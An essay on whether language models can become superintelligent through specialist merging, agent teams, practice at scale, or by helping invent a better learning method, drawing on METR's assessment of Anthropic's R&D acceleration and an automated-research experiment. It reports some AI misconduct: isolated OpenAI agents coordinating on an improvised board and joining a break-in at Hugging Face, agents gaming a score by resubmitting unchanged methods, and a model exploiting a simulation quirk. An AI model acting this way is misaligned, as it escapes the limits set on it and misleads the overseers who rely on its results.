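Developers now pretrain one general model and adapt it to each task, instead of training a new network each time. In 2023, a critic of Drexler's report illustrated the savings with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, 100 tasks cost $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the same 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion. The saving depends on how much of each skill the general model supplies, which is what the dispute over transfer is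 about.

Drexler revisited his report the same year. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas LLMs showed how one general technology could provide many services. But he thought general models also made specialisation easier, since developers can give them narrow roles through prompts or further training. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a well-organised collection of systems.

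### Merging specialists into one model

Some developers now train separate specialist models and then combine them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made several copies of one pretrained model and gave each a large amount of reinforcement learning in a single domain. The six main domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general work with software tools, programming as an agent, and web search. DeepSeek then trained one final model on examples that all the specialists had written for their own domains, a method called distillation. The final model performed only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's domain, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

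In that last stage, DeepSeek mixed the domains together, because training on one domain after another can damage earlier skills.

DeepSeek changed the method for its next model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new model wrote its own attempts, and more than ten specialists acted as its teachers. At each position, the training program compared the probabilities that the student and the relevant teacher gave to every possible next token. It then adjusted the student to reduce

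L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(π_θ ‖ πᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student, πᵢ is teacher i, and wᵢ sets how much that teacher counts. D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D(π_θ ‖ πᵢ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · log(π_θ(y) / πᵢ(y))

The sum covers every possible next token y. D is zero when the student and teacher give the same probabilities, and about 0.51 if the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Because the student wrote the text, it is corrected in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which a teacher's polished examples might never include. DeepSeek reports that this method practically avoids the losses that often occur when developers average the specialists' weights or train one model on every domain by reinforcement learning.

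Other developers use similar methods. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, including one for programming and one for office work, into a single model.

Merging preserves skills but doesn't by itself extend them. A student that learned perfectly from its teachers would match each specialist in that specialist's domain but not surpass it. No specialist teaches a task that falls between two domains, such as using a web search to settle one step of a proof, unless a developer trains one for it. Abreu and colleagues' model had trouble combining facts from different experts' areas, so we can't assume that merging alone will teach a model to combine skills.

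The specialists also provide some evidence on premise 2. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists built from one model that handles images and text. Each was the best of the five in its own domain, so practice helped most where it took place, although a specialist may also have improved in domains where it trailed. The two strongest specialists overall had started from models fine-tuned on several domains, which suggests that training on several domains helped too.

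### Teams of agents

Developers can also keep the specialists separate and let them work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls the possible result "patchwork AGI", general ability that emerges from a network of agents with complementary skills. For example, a group of agents might produce a financial analysis that none of them could write alone, with one finding the data, another doing the calculations and a third writing the text. This requires standard ways for agents to exchange requests and results. If each exchange is too hard to set up, agents form few connections and general ability comes later.

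Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use a simple model to show how a team can beat all its members. A job needs both coding and writing, and a team's competence is

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the team's average skills at coding and writing. This kind of average penalises weaknesses heavily. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 scores only 1.8, and so does a writer with skills of 1 and 9. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both and scores 5. An AI with a skill of 4 at both would beat every individual but lose to the team.

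By the same formula, a thousand copies of the coder still score 1.8. Copies of one LLM can do more work at once and try more approaches, but they share the same weaknesses. A team therefore makes up for a model's weaknesses only if its members have practised different things.

Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. In an example by Imas and colleagues, the team size that gives the most output per member is

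m = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y measures how well the members coordinate. At 0.75 the best size is 6, and at 0.95 it is 34. Above 1, output per member keeps rising however large the team gets. They chose these formulas to illustrate the idea and do not offer them as forecasts. Copies of one model might coordinate better than people, because they can pass on their complete working notes and have no careers of their own to protect.

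So far, LLM agents have coordinated rather badly. Imas and colleagues cite one study in which teams failed on 41–87% of tasks, for example because agents worked at cross purposes or lost information when handing over work. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. These studies date from 2025, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Agents trained together also easily settle into working alone.

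Agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged 70,000 messages on a board they improvised. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. But their discussions centred on false beliefs about how the test would score them. Coordination may improve with practice, as other skills do, but for now most of the progress seems to come from what individual agents can do.

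### The cost of practising everything

Vladimir Nesov has estimated how much practice developers could afford with the computing power of 2026 and 2027. A data centre that uses one gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. At $10 per million tokens, that pays for 300 trillion tokens. If a model makes 16 attempts at each task and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, a task takes about 300,000 tokens. So

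300 trillion tokens / 300,000 tokens per task = 1 billion tasks

A million training environments would be far more than anyone has built. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2's training included 24,667 programming tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. It also reports that a simulated copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A million environments at that price would cost $20 billion. The largest companies could conceivably pay this, but many kinds of work are harder to simulate than a website.

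A program can build some tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe one that starts with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and keeps those that come with a clear description and suitable tests. Less than 5% of them, 21,336, become usable tasks. Most other professions have no public archive of finished work with tests attached, so a program would have less to start from.

Someone who debated this with Nesov expects frontier models to be able to get good at any particular skill, but not at all of them, because developers have limited computing power and models need much more practice than people do. Teaching a skill to the first model takes a lot of computing power, but that model can then produce examples for others to learn from using much less. Sending it the work may take less still. The gains would then be spread over many systems, much as Drexler expected, and developers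 would merge the most widely useful skills into one model.

### The long tail of rare tasks

A billion practice tasks divided among a million types would give each type 1,000. Dividing them equally would be odd, though, because some types of work come up far more often than others. Suppose their frequency falls as one over their rank, so that the tenth most common type comes up a tenth as often as the most common. If a model has practised the k most common of N types, the share of all occurrences it has covered is

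c = H(k) / H(N), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k ≈ ln k + 0.577

With a million types, H(N) is about 14.39. For the top 10,000 types, H(k) is about 9.79, so practising 1% of the types covers 68% of occurrences. Practising the top 100,000 covers 84%. Each tenfold increase in the number of practised types adds 16 percentage points of coverage.

A typical job combines several tasks. If a job consists of ten tasks drawn independently, the chance that the model has practised all ten is c¹⁰, which is 2% for the model that has practised 10,000 types and 17% for the one that has practised 100,000. A model would have to practise about 860,000 of the million types to cover every task in 90% of jobs.

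These figures assume that the model always succeeds at what it has practised and always fails at everything else. Transfer changes the result considerably. If the model can also handle a share s of the remaining occurrences, total coverage rises to c + (1 − c)s:

| Types practised | Jobs fully covered without transfer | If the model can do half of the rest | If it can do 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
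| 10,000 | 2% | 17% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 17% | 43% | 85% |
| 860,000 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

If a model has practised 10,000 types of task, being able to do half of the rest helps as much as practising ten times as many types. Even fairly weak transfer could therefore save developers a great deal of work. Transfer is most needed for the rarest tasks, but these may also be the least like anything the model has practised, so it may help least with them.

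These estimates also depend on how many types of task exist, which nobody knows and which varies with how finely one divides them. With 100 million types, practising the 100,000 most common would cover only 64% of occurrences and 1% of jobs. The estimates assume that the tasks in a job are independent, but in real jobs they are related. A tax adviser's tasks, for example, mostly come from one field. In the extreme case, where a model has practised either all ten parts of a job or none of them, it would cover 84% of jobs instead of 17%. The list of task types would keep changing as people invented new kinds of work.

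### Broadly useful or superintelligent

A system with large gaps can still be very useful. In the independent case, the model that has practised 100,000 types can do at least nine of the ten parts in about half of all jobs. A person could do any missing part, and the employer would still save most of the work. But that model has practised only a tenth of the million types, so it is far from covering virtually every domain.

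Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single model, since they count a collective of millions of copies as one superintelligence. But the collective should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time. They place a system that only matches experts on a broad range of tasks between AGI and superintelligence. A collection of services that had each learned to work like a competent professional would therefore fall short of superintelligence, even if together they covered every task.

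A system built from practised skills could have gaps and still be superintelligent if it closed them quickly enough. No person has practised more than a tiny part of the list either, and people deal with an unfamiliar job by learning it or finding someone who knows it. By Nesov's figures, giving a model 1,000 practice tasks of a new type would cost about $3,000 in computing, so money would rarely be the obstacle. The system would also need to invent suitable tasks and recognise good answers in a subject that neither it nor its developers knew well.

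Nesov thinks models could learn to create their own practice tasks. A student reading a textbook notices confusions before being able to resolve them, and a model could turn each of its confusions into a puzzle that it understands well enough to pose but not yet to solve. Solving that puzzle would help it pose a harder one. Nesov's opponent doubts that choosing the right lessons is one skill that works in every subject. For example, a model trained in a simulated office may get high scores by exploiting a quirk of the simulation, and only somebody who knows real offices would notice that it had learned the wrong thing.

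If Nesov is right, a collection of bounded skills could keep extending itself into new subjects, and it would become superintelligent if its new skills were far enough above human level. The collection as a whole would be a general learner, even if none of its parts generalised well. If Nesov's opponent is right, experienced people would have to design and check the collection's practice in each field. It could become useful in one profession after another, but it would reach a new field only once human experts understood it well enough to teach it.

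## Could language models invent a more general successor?

Human experts understand AI research well enough to teach it, and AI companies are especially keen to automate it. So even if the sceptics are right that an LLM could never become superintelligent, it might still help find a learning method that could produce superintelligence.

### The argument in steps

The successor argument needs four claims:

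1. Some method of learning would generalise much better than today's LLMs do.
2. LLMs can find that method, or help people find it sooner.
3. Whoever runs the search can recognise the better method when it turns up.
4. A system trained with it would soon become superintelligent.

Few people dispute that a better learning method exists, since people learn from far less data than LLMs do. Thane Ruthenis doubts that LLMs can find one. Tom Reed doubts that a company could recognise such a method from inside a data centre, or that the new system would be superintelligent before it had worked in the outside world.

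Vladimir Nesov's version of the argument requires the least of LLMs. He suggests that a few more years of scaling might produce a system that is clunky and unsuited to many jobs, but just good enough to develop a better design within another year or two. It could learn each research topic slowly, by writing huge sets of practice problems and retraining on them. This would be wasteful, but the system would only have to succeed once. Nesov argues only that nobody can be confident whether this would work before trying it. The researcher he was debating expected LLMs to stall first, but wasn't sure.

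### How large an advance is missing?

People could also find the new method themselves. In an Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Scott Alexander arranges AI methods in a family tree. Today's chatbots descend from the transformer of 2017, which grew out of the deep learning of about 2010, which grew out of the neural networks of the 1950s. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm has to say how far back it will branch off. Yann LeCun would keep deep learning and drop the LLM, while Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

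Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if T years have passed since the last advance, the next will take about T more. One way to make this exact is

P(next advance within t years) = t / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance as large as that one is 25% within a little over five years. Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI will increasingly help them.

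The formula uses no information about AI, so its answer depends on how basic we assume the missing advance to be. If it is as basic as neural networks, which are about 70 years old, the formula gives a 25% chance that it will arrive within 23 years. The next advance as large as the transformer might also not be the one that is missing.

Alexander expects companies to adopt a better method quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers. He thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving, but would spend a few months trying existing proposals if progress stopped. Their reluctance to switch is a problem for the successor argument, because it suggests that they will use their automated researchers mainly to improve LLMs for as long as that works.

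### Faster progress towards the same limit

In a September 2026 essay, Ruthenis argues that using AI to improve LLMs would help developers reach the limit of what LLMs can do sooner, but wouldn't raise that limit. Automated research of this kind would therefore lead to superintelligence only if the current method would eventually have got there anyway, and Ruthenis thinks it wouldn't.

Each source of progress in language models is limited. Larger models are better at nearly everything, but developers can't enlarge them much faster than they already do. Better algorithms have contributed little. Better data comes from hiring skilled people, so developers can't get it faster than those people can produce it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves models only at tasks whose results a computer can check. An AI that took over AI research would become superhuman at what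 researchers do now and produce better models of the kind they already produce.

But automated researchers could look for methods other than the current one, as Ruthenis acknowledges. If LLMs could keep producing new concepts in AI research, they might find a better method even if they couldn't do the same in any other field. Ruthenis thought this unlikely, largely because the mathematical results up to then had seemed to lack new concepts. The Unique Games proof has since weakened that reason.

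Other people in the discussion doubted that the new method has to arrive as one big idea. Suppose researchers make 200 small changes, each letting a model learn as much from 5% less data. If the savings multiply, the model needs about 28,500 times less data, which is roughly the gap between an LLM and a person. Real improvements often overlap, though, and the record so far is not encouraging. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge for the view that most past efficiency gains came from better data, not better algorithms.

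Nesov sees no firm barrier between small discoveries and conceptual ones, since a deep idea may be a long chain of small discoveries that each depend on the last. LLMs make small discoveries as fast as they write, but developers train the results into the weights only when they build a new model. If developers could add each finding within days, models could complete the same chain much sooner. Nesov also disagrees that RLVR is narrow, because an LLM can act as the judge where no exact check exists. That judge may be wrong, which is the danger Reed's argument is about.

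### Judging progress from inside a data centre

Reed expects AI to automate AI research, but he doesn't expect superintelligence in other fields to follow quickly. In his example, Claude 8 is designing Claude 9 and has to determine whether a change has made Claude 9 better at being president. Claude 8 can only run a test of presidential skill, and a model tuned to that test may be no better at the job. Reed compares this to his preparation for Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game in which his weeks of planning are useless by about the fifth minute.

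Reed's point about missing data also applies to the search for a better learning algorithm, which seems like a way past the limits of training because people can learn as they go in unfamiliar places. He thinks researchers couldn't tell a good algorithm for continual learning from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Evolution had such problems, which a closed data centre lacks.

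The objection about testing seems too strong. Sutskever noted that people quickly learn mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have prepared them for it. So the test problems don't have to resemble the ones a learner will meet later. A company can also withhold a subject that people already understand from a model's training data. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay proposed training a model on no data about general relativity, giving it one textbook, and then assigning it the work of a competent graduate research assistant, and expected LLMs to fail. Despite the problem of leaks, a company that repeated this test with many subjects could compare learning algorithms without deploying any of them.

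Reed is more convincing about missing data, such as what customers will buy. A system might be a very fast learner when it is deployed and still need time in each field. Many copies could share what they learned from sales calls within days. But cancer research needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond, as Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, points out in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. A more intelligent system might run fewer failed experiments, but each experiment would still take as long.

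AI companies aren't closed off from the economy either, because they sell their models to businesses. Reed advises those businesses to realise how valuable their records are and bargain accordingly.

### How much faster is AI research getting?

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

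The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. So the speed-up is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

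METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the old pace, and everything else about 20%.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the two figures could both be right. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by

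S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work makes the whole only twice as fast, and even an infinite speed-up on that 55% would give a factor of just 2.2. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier estimate, used similar reasoning. It put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 and in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2, because progress also depends on other labour, computing power for experiments, and larger training runs.

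Counting code doesn't answer this question. In July, METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise in code output fits two opposite explanations. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster while the extra code was worth little, because other parts of the work held researchers up, or coding may have sped up much less while the extra code was very valuable.

METR's estimate has other weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see what the improvements consisted of or tell whether any of them were new methods. The index doesn't show this either, because it gives each model a single number.

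### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads" the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

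The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large, even if the exact figures are uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A more important limit for the successor argument is that a person still chooses the problem at AL4, and only at AL5 would the system identify it. So a company could reach 100% at AL4 without any model having proposed a new line of research.

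Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company says these gaps separate today's AI from a system that could design its own successor.

The gap seems to be narrowing for small decisions. gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared models' and people's choices of the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good project, and newer models did no better than chance at ranking research proposals in *TASTE*.

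### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The clearest public experiment on automated research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and made-up claims. Five agents at a time worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

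The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults when tested on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

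For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help.

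The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The experiment shows that agents can search well when someone has defined the goal and each attempt takes half an hour, but it is weaker evidence of whether they have better ideas than people.

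The agents' attempts look very much like work within a known method. On flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach, and on power-seeking, 95% used another standard technique. Without the initial literature survey, their improvement on flattery fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this comes from single runs. When Chen and colleagues added a judge that accepted only novel proposals, the agents produced more unusual methods, which scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the new method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery.

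In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's score on a safety audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A weaker model had thus done part of the work of finishing a stronger one. But Sonnet was only allowed to write training data, so the trial couldn't have produced a new training method.

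Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating, as Reed fears, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### Has a model found a new method?

Nobody appears to have publicly reported an LLM discovering a way of learning that generalises better than its own. The known changes of method came from people. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which human researchers developed in 2024. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic on the unusually large jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time.

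Those models were weaker than the ones Anthropic used in October. Even so, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A participant in the debate over Ruthenis's essay suggested GPT-6 Astra as a possible exception to the slow progress in algorithms. Astra allegedly passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it reason more before writing each token. If so, its design has changed, but it is still an LLM, and there is no indication that a model came up with the idea.

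The absence of a public case is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that had one would have good reason to keep it secret. We should also expect few cases, because a new method usually competes with one that thousands of people have spent years tuning, and its advantage may appear only at great scale. An agent that tests each idea for half an hour on one chip would probably discard such a method. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker can verify a strange construction at once, which may partly explain why unexpected ideas have appeared there first.

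### The forecasts for 2027

METR's report persuaded several forecasters that the successor argument may be tested soon. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes the November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

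These forecasts have moved much earlier in a year. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. The METR report was the biggest reason for the latest change, so its uncertainty carries over to the forecasts. thezvi considers the shift reasonable but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%.

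The two milestones are very close together. If the superhuman researcher were certain to arrive in 2027, the group's figures would imply a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work by the end of that year. If its arrival is less than certain, the figures imply a higher chance that the second milestone follows by the end of 2027 once the first is reached that year. The forecast therefore depends on AI that is good at AI research becoming good at almost everything else within months. Ruthenis and Reed could accept the first milestone and still reject the second.

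Using a more cautious model, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate a roughly 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress three years of AI progress into one. Three more years of progress like the recent ones would be a lot. If that progress brought only better scores on practised tasks, Ruthenis would be right that automation had sped up the same method. A model that could learn a subject withheld from its training from one textbook would be much better evidence that automated research had found a new method.
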